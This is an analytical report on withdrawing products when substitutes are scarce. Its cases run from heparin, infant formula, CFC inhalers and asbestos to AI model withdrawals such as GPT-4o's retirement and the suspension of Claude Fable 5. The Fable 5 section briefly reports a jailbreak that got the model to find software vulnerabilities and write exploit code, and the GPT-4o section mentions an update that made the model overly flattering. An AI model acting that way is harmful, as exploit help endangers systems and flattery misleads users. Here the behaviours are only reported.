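Nitrosamines may cause cancer after many years, so waiting a few months to withdraw a drug adds little risk, whereas the contaminant in heparin could kill a patient within an hour.

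Heparin is a blood thinner made from pig intestines. Hospitals use it in dialysis and heart surgery, often with no ready alternative, and Baxter supplied about half of the US market. After dialysis patients at a children's hospital in St Louis had severe allergic reactions, Baxter recalled nine lots on 17 January 2008. Reactions continued with other lots. On 11 February FDA announced that Baxter had stopped making its multi-dose vials, but that hospitals could keep using existing stock because the agency feared a sudden shortage would be more dangerous than the reactions. It advised doctors to use another supplier's heparin if they could, and otherwise to give the lowest possible dose slowly and watch the patient closely.

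Baxter recalled nearly all its remaining heparin at the end of February, once FDA was satisfied that the other main supplier, APP Pharmaceuticals, could meet demand. The full recall therefore waited a little over two weeks for a substitute.

This is stronger evidence about timing than the Rezulin case, in which rivals and new evidence of harm arrived over the same year. The evidence on heparin did change somewhat, as reports of reactions kept rising in February, but investigators did not identify the contaminant until March. It was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheap substance that standard tests could not distinguish from heparin. APP also relied on raw heparin from China, so its product could have had the same fault, but investigators did not find the contaminant in it.

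Waiting probably harmed some patients. FDA eventually received reports of 81 deaths among heparin patients who had allergic reactions or low blood pressure, although it could not establish that the drug had caused each one. It is hard to say how many of these deaths a full recall on 11 February would have prevented, or how many surgical and dialysis patients would have been harmed without heparin.

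### Abbott's formula plant, 2022

On 17 February 2022 Abbott recalled Similac, Alimentum and EleCare powdered infant formula made at its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, and stopped production there. By the end of the month FDA knew of four infants who had consumed formula from the plant and become infected with *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can cause meningitis in newborns. Two of them died. Inspectors found *Cronobacter* in the plant, but it did not genetically match the samples available from the sick infants, and Abbott maintained that no evidence linked its formula to the illnesses.

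Abbott made about 40% of US infant formula, and its Sturgis plant alone made about a fifth. Other manufacturers could not quickly make up the difference, and tariffs and FDA's labelling and nutrition rules had kept nearly all foreign formula out. About half of the formula sold in the country went to families on WIC, a federal nutrition programme, and each state's programme normally paid for only one manufacturer's brand. In the many states with Abbott contracts, parents could not use their benefits to buy another company's formula, even when it was in stock, until officials waived the rule.

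The severity of the shortage is disputed. Datasembly, a company that tracks retail stock, put the national out-of-stock rate at 43% in early May and at over 70% by the end of the month. The White House preferred figures from IRI, another market research company, which showed about 20% out of stock in May, compared with about 10% before the recall. The companies measured different things. A count of missing products goes up when a shop runs out of several sizes of one brand, even if it has other formula. The White House also said manufacturers were producing more formula in the spring than before the recall. Parents who were buying extra tins, or who needed a particular type, could still find the shelves empty.

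Formula for infants with special medical needs was much harder to replace. Some babies have metabolic disorders that make ordinary formula dangerous, and others have severe allergies or bowel conditions. Sturgis was the main or only source of a few products, and Abbott still had unshipped stock there. At the end of April FDA said it would not object if Abbott released specialised and metabolic formulas case by case to patients who urgently needed them. The agency reasoned that the benefit might outweigh the risk of infection for these patients, and it told parents to consult a doctor first. In May it extended the arrangement to about 300,000 tins of EleCare, which is for infants who cannot tolerate ordinary proteins.

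These exemptions resemble the one for Lotronex and are good evidence for the claim about form. The formula came from the same plant and carried the same suspected hazard, but FDA treated it differently because some infants had nothing else. The exemptions still came ten weeks after the shutdown, so the patients with the fewest alternatives waited longest for a decision that FDA could have made in February.

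Ordinary formula is evidence against the claim that substitutes decide whether a product is withdrawn. Abbott recalled it and closed the plant, and FDA did not let it back on sale when the shortage grew. Poor forecasting cannot fully explain this, because Robert Califf, FDA's commissioner, told Congress in May that the agency had known closing the plant would cause supply problems but had no choice, given the insanitary conditions there.

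Officials tried to increase the supply of substitutes instead. FDA relaxed its import rules in mid-May, and the government flew in formula from Europe. FDA had also allowed varenicline tablets in from Canada, but in that case it relaxed the limit on the impurity too. Abbott restarted production in June, but a storm flooded the plant and production stopped again within two weeks. Abbott did not resume making Similac there until late August.

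The nature of the hazard probably explains much of the difference. FDA could calculate the harm from taking slightly contaminated losartan for six months and judge it acceptable. No level of bacteria in formula was tolerable, because bacteria multiply once a parent mixes the powder with water, and a single feed can infect a newborn. Most infants could also take another company's formula, though it could be hard to find, and few went without formula altogether. Shelf counts therefore overstate how many infants had no substitute.

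The heparin case shows that a withdrawal can be delayed even when the hazard is acute, since hospitals went on using vials that might kill a patient. But hospitals could monitor patients and treat a reaction at once, and they had to wait only a couple of weeks for supplies from APP. Parents using formula at home could not tell whether a tin was contaminated, and in February nobody could promise that other manufacturers would soon make enough.

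## Inhalers and asbestos: how law decides that a substitute is good enough

When contaminated medicines ran short, FDA decided drug by drug how much weight to give the shortage. For a few kinds of product, the law settles this in advance by allowing sales only while there is no adequate substitute. Such a law has to define "adequate", and the US rule on asthma inhalers does so in unusual detail.

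A metered-dose inhaler is a small pressurised can that sprays a measured dose of medicine for the patient to breathe in. For decades the propellant was a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) gas. Patients breathe nearly all of it out again, and it rises into the stratosphere and destroys ozone. This exposes everyone, not only the patients who benefit from the inhalers, to more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

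### The essential-use exemption

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, ended the production and import of CFCs in developed countries from 1996, except for uses that its members agreed were essential. A use is essential if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and if no technically and economically feasible alternative is acceptable for health and the environment. Countries had to apply for an exemption each year, and from 1994 the United States obtained one for inhalers that treat asthma and chronic lung disease.

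US law also bans the sale of non-essential products containing CFCs, and FDA decides which medical products are essential. It keeps the list in a regulation, 21 CFR 2.125. From 1978 FDA could add uses to this list but had no procedure for removing them. It created one in FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Essential-Use Determinations* (2002). FDA may now end a drug's exemption if it finds that:

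- a product without ozone-depleting gas is on sale that has the same active ingredient, route and medical use, and is about as convenient
- makers have, or will have, enough supplies and production capacity to meet patients' needs
- there is adequate data on how the new product has performed in ordinary use in the US
- the new product and other available products adequately serve patients who medically needed the old one.

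If two or more new drug applications cover the old versions, at least two replacements must be on sale. The current text of *Use of ozone-depleting substances in foods, drugs, devices, or cosmetics* (eCFR) also lets FDA end an exemption when companies no longer sell the product or when the use would no longer qualify for a new exemption.

### Albuterol, condition by condition

Albuterol, which most other countries call salbutamol, opens the airways quickly during an asthma attack. FDA regarded albuterol inhalers as lifesaving for some patients. By 2005, two versions used a different propellant, a hydrofluoroalkane (HFA) that does not harm ozone. Schering-Plough had sold Proventil HFA, made by 3M, since 1996, and GSK had sold Ventolin HFA since February 2002. FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designations* (2005) found that the two products would meet every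 condition by the end of 2008.

Nobody disputed that the drug, route and medical use were the same, but some patients complained about convenience. One said that Ventolin HFA took more force to press, and another that users could no longer tell whether an inhaler was empty by seeing if it floated. FDA replied that the float test had never been accurate. The agency disregarded differences too small to stop patients from using their medicine properly.

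Supply was the hardest condition to judge. Companies expected US patients to need about 50 million HFA inhalers a year, and in 2004 GSK was making about 300,000 at its US plant. GSK and 3M each said it could make 30 million a year by the end of 2005, and both wanted the ban to start then. FDA refused to rely on these forecasts because the companies had supplied no construction schedules or training plans. If production fell behind, FDA would have to postpone the ban, and patients might stop believing any date it gave. FDA therefore added three years as a safety margin.

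When FDA assessed experience in use, it counted only the two products that had been on sale for more than three years. It left out a third HFA inhaler, IVAX's, which went on sale in December 2004. FDA had been less strict in 2000, when it called Rezulin's rivals equally beneficial after they had been on sale for less than a year.

Price mostly determined whether patients would be adequately served. Generic CFC inhalers cost about $13.50 on average in early 2004, compared with about $39.50 for the HFA versions, and patents were likely to keep generic HFA inhalers off the market for years. FDA estimated that an uninsured patient would pay $95 more a year and that albuterol sales might fall by 1% or 2%. It still concluded that price would not force patients to go without, partly because the manufacturers had promised help. GSK offered to freeze its price until the end of 2007, give doctors 2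 million free inhalers a year and distribute at least 3 million $10 coupons.

This was the weakest of FDA's findings. A critic calculated that GSK's main assistance programme supplied inhalers to only about 1.4% of the uninsured patients who needed albuterol. FDA accepted many of the critic's concerns but expected the programmes to grow. It could only urge the companies to direct help to the poorest patients.

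The ban also allowed no exceptions. A proposal at an adviser's meeting would have kept some CFC inhalers available for emergencies, but FDA said that under the Clean Air Act a use is either essential or it is not. FDA could not release old inhalers case by case, the way it later released Abbott's specialised infant formula.

### What patients paid

A 2015 study led by Harvard physician and economist Anupam Jena examined how the ban affected privately insured patients between 2004 and 2010. It covered more than 140,000 asthma patients in 77 health plans, according to Harvard Medical School's *Out of Breath and Out of Pocket*. Patients paid an average of $13.60 per albuterol prescription in 2004, $25.00 immediately after the ban and $21.00 by the end of 2010.

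Use of generic CFC inhalers fell steeply from the end of 2006, but increased use of HFA inhalers offset nearly all of the loss. Jena and his colleagues estimated that each $10 rise in patients' costs reduced use by 0.92 percentage points among adults and 0.54 among children. They found no effect on asthma-related hospital admissions, emergency visits or outpatient visits. Total albuterol use fell steadily throughout the period, so the ban can explain only part of that decline.

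*Impact of Copayment Changes on Children's Albuterol Inhaler Use and Costs* (Galbraith, Fung and colleagues, 2016) compared children with asthma in four health plans, two that charged more for the new inhalers and two that kept the generic charge. Families in the plans that raised charges paid $6.11 more a month per child using albuterol, compared with $0.36 more in the others, but the children's use did not differ significantly.

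So FDA's forecast held up fairly well for insured patients. The condition about adequate service mattered most for uninsured patients, who had no insurer to absorb most of the price rise, but neither study included them. OINDPnews' *JAMA Internal Medicine articles on the impact of the CFC to HFA* (2015) reports that the editors of JAMA Internal Medicine, which published Jena's study, said manufacturers had used the ban to raise the price of an inhaler from about $13 to more than $50.

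The editors also doubted the environmental benefit. Harvard Medical School cited an estimate that inhalers had produced less than a thousandth of CFC emissions, and noted that the new propellant is a powerful greenhouse gas. FDA had answered a similar objection in 2005, saying that Congress had told it to decide whether inhalers were essential, not how much good their removal would do. It added that countries complied with the treaty voluntarily, so continued US sales could encourage others to ignore it. In terms of the decision rule, FDA tests coverage and the substitute's quality under 21 CFR 2.125, and largely assumes the harm H.

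### Primatene Mist: a substitute that somebody could make

Primatene Mist, which contained epinephrine (adrenaline), was the best-known non-prescription asthma inhaler in the United States. Its owner, Wyeth, estimated that 2 to 3 million people used non-prescription epinephrine inhalers. No CFC-free version existed, so FDA could not use the conditions it had applied to albuterol. Instead, it asked whether epinephrine would still qualify for a new exemption. To qualify, a product had to face substantial technical barriers to being made without CFCs and provide an important public health benefit that patients could not get otherwise. Its emissions also had to be insignificant, or its benefit large enough to justify them.

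A product loses the exemption if it fails any one of the three requirements. FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designation (Epinephrine)* (2008) found no substantial technical barriers to reformulation, because manufacturers had already reformulated at least nine other inhaled drugs, including albuterol, a close chemical relative of epinephrine. It therefore ended the exemption from 31 December 2011 without deciding whether users had an adequate replacement.

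FDA did discuss replacements, and considered albuterol at least as good a treatment as Primatene Mist. Its advisers had voted 11 to 7 to end the exemption. But albuterol needed a prescription, and some people used Primatene Mist, which did not, because they could not easily see a doctor. FDA pointed to free samples and low-cost drug programmes, and argued that asthma patients who saw a doctor might get better treatment. It thought it "very doubtful" that non-prescription sale provided a benefit people could not get otherwise, but made no formal finding.

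The requirement about technical barriers thus allowed FDA to withdraw a product because someone could make a substitute, whether or not anyone had. FDA did not approve a reformulated Primatene Mist until November 2018 (Mezher, 2018, *OTC Asthma Inhaler to Return to Market After Seven Years*). For the seven years it was off the market, its former users could get an approved inhaler only by prescription. Several medical societies opposed its return because they did not want people treating their own asthma, so they would not have seen the gap as a loss.

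FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designation (Flunisolide, etc.)* removed most other inhaled drugs from the list of essential uses in 2010. FDA removed two more products in 2016, when alternatives existed and companies no longer sold the CFC versions (FDA (2016)). By July 2026 only one essential use remained, for certain anaesthetics applied to mucous membranes through a thin tube.

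### Asbestos: a different deadline for each use

Asbestos, a fibrous mineral once common in brakes, pipes and insulation, causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most asbestos products in 1989 under the Toxic Substances Control Act. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, partly because EPA had not properly weighed the dangers of the substitutes. The court reasoned that brakes without asbestos might cause more road deaths, and noted that one replacement for asbestos pipe was made from vinyl chloride, also a carcinogen.

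Congress rewrote section 6 of the Act in 2016. When EPA decides whether to ban a use, and how long to allow for the transition, it must now consider, as far as practicable, whether technically and economically feasible alternatives that are better for health or the environment will be reasonably available when the ban takes effect. EPA only has to consider alternatives, whereas FDA must find that each of its conditions is met before it can end an exemption such as albuterol's. EPA can also grant time-limited exemptions for critical uses with no feasible safer alternative.

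EPA's 2024 rule banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that US companies still imported, on different dates.

| Use of chrysotile | Deadline in the 2024 rule |
|---|---|
| Vehicle brakes, oilfield brake blocks, most other gaskets | November 2024 |
| Sheet gaskets in most chemical plants | May 2026 |
| Sheet gaskets in titanium dioxide production | May 2029 |
| Sheet gaskets at the Savannah River nuclear site | End of 2037 |
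| Diaphragms in chlorine plants | May 2029, or up to 2036 for companies converting several plants |

EPA gave chlorine plants more time because rebuilding them is slow and cities use chlorine to disinfect drinking water. Other plants already made chlorine without asbestos, so the obstacle was the switching cost K, not the lack of a substitute. EPA gave the longest deadlines only to companies converting several plants to membrane technology, the most expensive option. It also acknowledged that the replacement materials contain more PFAS, a group of very persistent chemicals, some of which are harmful.

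Both industry and health campaigners challenged the rule in court. In June 2025 EPA said it would reconsider the ban, but in July it dropped that plan and left the deadlines in place.

### Who has to prove that there is no substitute

REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to keep using a substance. After a set date, nobody may use a listed substance of very high concern without authorisation. If the applicant cannot show adequate control of the risk, the European Commission may authorise the use only when its social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and there are no suitable alternatives. To be suitable, an alternative must reduce the overall risk and be technically and economically feasible for the applicant. In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled an authorisation for lead chromate pigments because the Commission had not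 properly established that there were no suitable alternatives.

FDA's benefit-risk framework, which its reviewers use to assess new drugs, is much looser. It covers the condition, current treatment options, the benefit, and the risk and its management. Reviewers record how well existing treatments meet patients' needs and how certain the evidence is. This makes FDA's judgement about substitutes easier to inspect, but the findings don't require a particular decision.

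### Delay, and deadlines that create substitutes

A maker can exploit any test of this kind by arguing that the new product is less convenient, that its supply is uncertain or that nobody has used it for long enough. The maker can keep selling the old product while the argument lasts. Twelve years passed between the approval of the first HFA albuterol inhaler and the end of the CFC versions. FDA spent five of those years, from 1997 to 2002, just writing a procedure for ending exemptions, and its first notice drew almost 10,000 comments.

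The albuterol dispute does not fit this objection neatly. GSK, Schering-Plough and 3M wanted the ban three years earlier than FDA did, and they stood to gain from it because their patented inhalers would replace cheap generics. A test based on substitutes gives the seller of the new product a reason to exaggerate its readiness and the seller of the old one a reason to deny it, so FDA was right to be suspicious of the forecasts.

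But waiting until a substitute is plentiful can mean waiting indefinitely, because companies have little reason to build factories for a product that costs three times as much as the one it would replace. GSK and Schering-Plough told FDA that they would reconsider their expansion plans if the ban came much later than 2005. Their warning was partly a bargaining position, but Dooley (2006), in *The Beat*, reported that the new inhalers were in short supply and that some manufacturers hesitated to switch fully while cheaper ones were available. FDA's rule avoids this delay by counting production capacity that "will exist" by the deadline. The prospect of a ban also seems to have encouraged development. Eleven HFA inhalers reached the market between 1996 and 2008, according to *The History of Therapeutic Aerosols*, although some might have appeared anyway as companies sought new patents.

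A deadline doesn't guarantee that a substitute will be ready in time. The Tan Sheet's *Primatene Mist To Be Unavailable After 2010* (2007) reported that Wyeth had decided to let Primatene Mist lapse instead of reformulating it. Armstrong, which made epinephrine inhalers for pharmacies' own brands, told FDA that it expected approval of a CFC-free version by early 2011. FDA moved the deadline from the end of 2010 to the end of 2011, partly to give Armstrong time. FDA then turned down an earlier application for the reformulated inhaler, according to OINDPnews' *FDA approves OTC Primatene Mist for mild asthma* (2018). Armstrong's parent company, Amphastar, won approval almost eight years later than Armstrong had forecast.

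Deadlines are therefore safest when the substitute already works and the remaining task is to build factories or convert plants, as with albuterol and chlorine. When no approved substitute exists yet, a regulator that fixes the date in advance is relying on a company's forecast, and users suffer if it is wrong. FDA could take that risk with Primatene Mist because most of its users could switch to prescription albuterol, but the risk would have been much harder to justify for albuterol itself.

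## GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5: what users turned to when a model was withdrawn

Before the FDA could end the exemption for albuterol inhalers, it had to find that the replacements would serve patients adequately. AI companies mostly decide for themselves when a new model is good enough to replace an old one. In August 2025 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, and some users objected so strongly that the company brought GPT-4o back within days.

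### GPT-4o's two removals

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested on social media, many under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

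OpenAI (2026) later said that these subscribers had needed more time to move some kinds of work, such as developing creative ideas, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. In the same announcement, on 29 January 2026, it said it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users chose the model each day.

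ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure understates demand among those who had a choice, because people on the free service could not select GPT-4o. Some GPT-4o users may also have given up on it earlier, since from September 2025 ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, whichever one the user had picked.

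The second protest was larger than the first. Wu found that posts under the hashtag peaked around the February retirement, yet OpenAI did not reverse its decision, so the volume of protest cannot explain why it reversed course in August. Users had two weeks' notice the second time, and paying subscribers had been able to use the old and new models side by side for six months. Most of them had switched, though OpenAI chose which usage figure to publish and had a commercial interest in showing that few people would miss the model. The August reversal thus turned an abrupt withdrawal into an unplanned phase-out, as the claim about substitutes predicts when a replacement exists but some users need time to adopt it.

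### What the objectors were losing

OpenAI presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model, but many people who objected to GPT-4o's withdrawal wanted something other than greater capability. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, 27% described an emotional attachment to it, and 6% described both. People who depended on it for work had learned its quirks and built prompts and routines around them. Some of them also found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable.

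The second group regarded GPT-4o as a companion. One user said their companion, Rui, was no longer Rui without GPT-4o. Another chatbot could not be the same companion, even if it was kinder or cleverer, so coverage for these users was close to zero however many rivals were on sale.

Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and looked for people's reasons for keeping the model. About 22,900 posts gave a reason, and each could count under two headings.

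| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11% |

*Figures from Wu, rounded.*

Although 28% of these posts complained that nothing equivalent existed, only 2.3% of all the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another service. Lai also found few accounts of people moving to a rival. Neither study can show how common refusal was, since people who happily moved to GPT-5 or Google's Gemini had little reason to post under a hashtag for keeping GPT-4o. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, while Wu's came from 6,270, which averaged almost ten posts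 each. Wu used another AI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts.

Part of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. In Lai's sample, 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also demanded rights or fair treatment, against 15% of other posts. The share was 52% among posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", but there were only 31 such posts. A better replacement would not have satisfied people who objected to having no say. Notice and a period of continued access might have satisfied some of them.

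OpenAI was trying to reduce some of what users missed. In April 2025 it had reversed an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and it later listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, according to Wu. A perfect copy of GPT-4o would have had the same fault. OpenAI made the later models warmer, so it apparently thought it could separate the warmth from the unhealthy reliance. It did not give emotional reliance as a reason for retiring GPT-4o.

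*What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford working paper, uses choice experiments from March 2026 to estimate how much US adults would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The mean was $124.50 and the median only $11.40, so a minority must value chatbots very highly. These figures cover all chatbots together, and people would usually want less to give up a single model. But GPT-4o's most attached users, like the arthritis patients who could not safely take ibuprofen, may have lost far more than the average user.

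Some users tried to make their own substitute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described their efforts in the days before the retirement. GPT-4o also remained available through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. But Wu notes that the updated version used in ChatGPT had its own name in the API, and that OpenAI removed it on 17 February, four days after the retirement. The most recent fixed version left in the API dated from November 2024.

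### Fable 5 and the export-control order

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, makes the Claude models. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners to use in defending computer systems.

Three days later, on a Friday evening, the US government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer testing access with a script, recorded Fable 5 failing just before 10 p.m. Washington time, about four and a half hours after the order arrived. The error message included an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older Claude model.

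The government cited national security but said little in public about its reasons. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic said at the time that the letter contained no details, and that the company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

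Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic described this as routine defensive work that other models could also do. Most of what is publicly known about the government's case for acting against Anthropic therefore comes from the company itself, which had reason to make the case look weak. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter of 26 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic and noted its commitment to work with the government on security assessments.

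That day the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It admitted that the filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and some users complained that the model had got worse. Lotronex came back for a limited group of patients, whereas Fable 5 came back for everyone but for a narrower range of tasks.

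### Where Fable 5's users went

During the 18-day suspension, customers could still use every Claude model except Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Opus 4.8. They could also use rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, or open-weight models, which a company can download and run on its own computers. There appear to be no published figures on how many Fable 5 users chose each option.

The closest evidence is on subscriptions. The data company YipitData used emailed receipts to follow 2,439 Americans who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025. On 30 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off, about 92% had an active Claude subscription. A quarter had kept only Claude and 5% had kept only ChatGPT. The suspension evidently did not drive many of these customers away, but the data do not show which model they were using in June. Some unhappy customers may also have been waiting for a paid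 month to run out.

Indian executives told NDTV that the shutdown had disrupted companies' work, and one called it an "operational shock". They gave no figures for lost work or for how many companies changed models. Several recommended that businesses plan for such shutdowns.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 would have been a weak test of dependence even with good usage data, because the model had been on sale for only three days. Anyone who used Claude for work on 8 June was using a model that was still available on 13 June. Few companies could have redesigned their work around Fable 5 in three days, so most could easily go back to the model they had used before. British patients taking Romozin were in a similar position when it was withdrawn in 1997, two months after its launch. Greenberg Traurig noted that companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model had more to lose. Their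 systems could have failed even though nobody had chosen to move them to Fable 5.

The shutdown shows that a government can stop general access to a leading model within hours. It is unclear whether the availability of substitutes influenced the order, since neither Anthropic's account nor Lutnick's quoted remarks suggest that officials considered them. Customers would probably have resisted far more if the order had covered a model they had used for a year.

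### Belo: a second supplier on hand

In April 2026 Anthropic cut off Belo, a financial technology company, after automated systems flagged its activity as a breach of the usage policy. Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, said more than 60 accounts had stopped working without warning or explanation, Financial Express reported. Anthropic told Belo that Anthropic staff had reviewed the flags and that the company could appeal through a form. Molina complained on X, and Anthropic restored access after more than 15 hours. Molina said it had apparently been a false alarm.

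Belo already had Gemini, so it did not need to find or buy a substitute. But Molina said that moving to Gemini meant losing the staff's past conversations in Claude and the connections they had built between Claude and the company's other systems. He called this a matter of time rather than a critical problem, although his first posts had described Claude as a fundamental tool for getting work done.

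Switching costs matter more in a short interruption than in a long one, because the user pays them once and recovers them only gradually. Suppose a substitute restores a share r of the value of each working day, and that switching costs K days of work. Switching pays only if the interruption lasts longer than

K / r days.

As an invented example, if moving to Gemini had taken Belo two days of work and Gemini then did 80% of what Claude did, the move would have broken even after 2 / 0.8, or 2.5 days. A 15-hour interruption would be much shorter than that, and the 18-day Fable 5 suspension much longer. Without a full move, Belo's staff could still have used Gemini for new tasks that needed no history.

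A company in Belo's position does not know how long the interruption will last. Anthropic had told Belo that it was revoking access, but gave no date for a decision on any appeal. Waiting could mean weeks of lost work, but a company that switches would incur the switching cost K for nothing if its accounts came back the next morning. A second supplier removes that dilemma only if the company has already copied its histories and connections across and keeps them up to date, which means incurring the switching cost in advance, even if it is never cut off.

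### How often people change provider

Belo's account describes one company's experience, but several larger studies measure switching. Most track what people do when a new model arrives, because companies launch models far more often than they suddenly withdraw them.

Egan, Russel, Shi and Yao examined US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in an October 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Their main sample covered 82 million consumers, of whom 2.9% were paying for at least one of these services in April 2026. Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* reports that they estimated that providers kept between 20% and 45% of their customers each year, depending on the provider. Switching increased around major model releases. Fewer subscribers paid for several services at once as each service became more capable,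 and the researchers inferred from an economic model that customers had become more willing to switch between them.

Low retention does not mean that switching was easy, because some customers who left probably stopped paying for AI altogether or moved to a free version, which card records cannot show. The records also leave out companies' contracts. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and one of its authors is a paid consultant to Fiserv, which supplied the data, although he says Fiserv did not direct the study.

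PNC, a US bank, concluded from its customers' payments that AI subscriptions are "getting stickier", according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. The average subscription had lasted seven months. This conflicts with the card study less than it seems to, because an average of seven months is compatible with most subscribers leaving within a year. The average may also understate loyalty, since many subscriptions in a growing market are too new to have lasted longer. YipitData found that 80% of people who paid only for ChatGPT in December were still paying six months later. If they kept leaving at that rate, about 65% would remain after a year, well above the card study's range. But YipitData started with everyone subscribed on a given date, including many long-standing customers, who are less likely to leave.

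In Britain, Datta, Lambert and Schneider analysed 14.2 million bank and card accounts. According to Infobae's *El gasto anual de los británicos en inteligencia artificial* (2026), Claude's share of direct spending on AI subscriptions rose from 7.4% in December 2025 to 29.4% in July 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from 73.5% to 52.5%. About a fifth of Claude's new subscribers had cancelled a paid ChatGPT subscription. The others had never paid for ChatGPT or still did, so most of Claude's growth did not come from people replacing ChatGPT. New sign-ups rose 39.5% around major Anthropic releases, compared with 10% in a randomly chosen period.

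Businesses appear to add suppliers too. Ramp, which issues corporate cards, found that the share of its customers paying Anthropic rose from 16.6% to 44.8% in the year to October 2026, while the share paying OpenAI stayed at 40.6%, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). But a firm that pays two suppliers may not be ready to use either one for everything. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that more firms were using several models but most still concentrated their use on one. They thought firms were mainly experimenting and did not rely on several models over the long term.

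*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on which models replace which. It uses three months of data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models by the same method. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell clearly, while use of rivals such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek did not noticeably change. Two Gemini releases seemed to attract additional use without taking it from any competitor.

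Changing model on OpenRouter takes little effort, so the difficulty of switching cannot alone explain why Claude's users stayed with Claude. Fradkin suggested that they may have valued qualities that benchmarks miss, trusted the brand, or used coding tools that worked better with Claude. The closest substitute for a Claude model was another Claude model, which makes Opus 4.8 the most likely replacement for Fable 5's users. However, the data are from early 2025, and OpenRouter's customers were mostly programmers and people talking to fictional characters.

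These studies probably make switching look easier than it would be after a withdrawal. People who move to a new model voluntarily have decided that it is worth the trouble, and people who would find switching hard stay where they are, but a withdrawal forces both groups to move.

### Keeping an older version ready

If users most readily accept another model from the same maker, the obvious fallback is an older version that still works. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) called for contingency plans, and developers have since begun to use older models as fallbacks in different ways.

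During the 2026 suspension, Anthropic told customers to use Opus 4.8 instead. Since July, Opus 4.8 has automatically handled individual requests that Fable 5's filter blocks. This switch disrupts users very little, because they stay in the same conversation and software. It also lets a developer restrict a dangerous ability without withdrawing the whole model, which would be a much greater loss for users.

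OpenAI lets business and education customers turn on some older models for a limited transition period while they adapt their work, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. This would help only if OpenAI withdrew a model for reasons that allowed time to move. If the new model turned out to be dangerous, its users would need an older one that was still running and that they had recently used.

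Developers also retire the models that users might fall back on. GPT-5.1, one of the models that OpenAI had made warmer after the #keep4o protest, left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. That was less than a month after GPT-4o. OpenAI said that retiring models lets it concentrate on the ones most people use. This is a reasonable argument for retiring a version that hardly anyone chooses, but few people use a fallback until they need it, so low usage is a poor guide to whether a developer should keep one. Lai proposed that companies keep optional access to retired models, or archives of them, and find ways to carry parts of a user's relationship with a model over to its successor.

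An older version would not have helped Belo, which lost every Claude model at once. A company in that position needs a different supplier or a model it runs itself. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint suggested combining leading, older and open-weight models, according to IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*. An Indian executive interviewed by NDTV recommended putting a software layer between a company's systems and the AI model, so that engineers can replace the model without rebuilding everything else.

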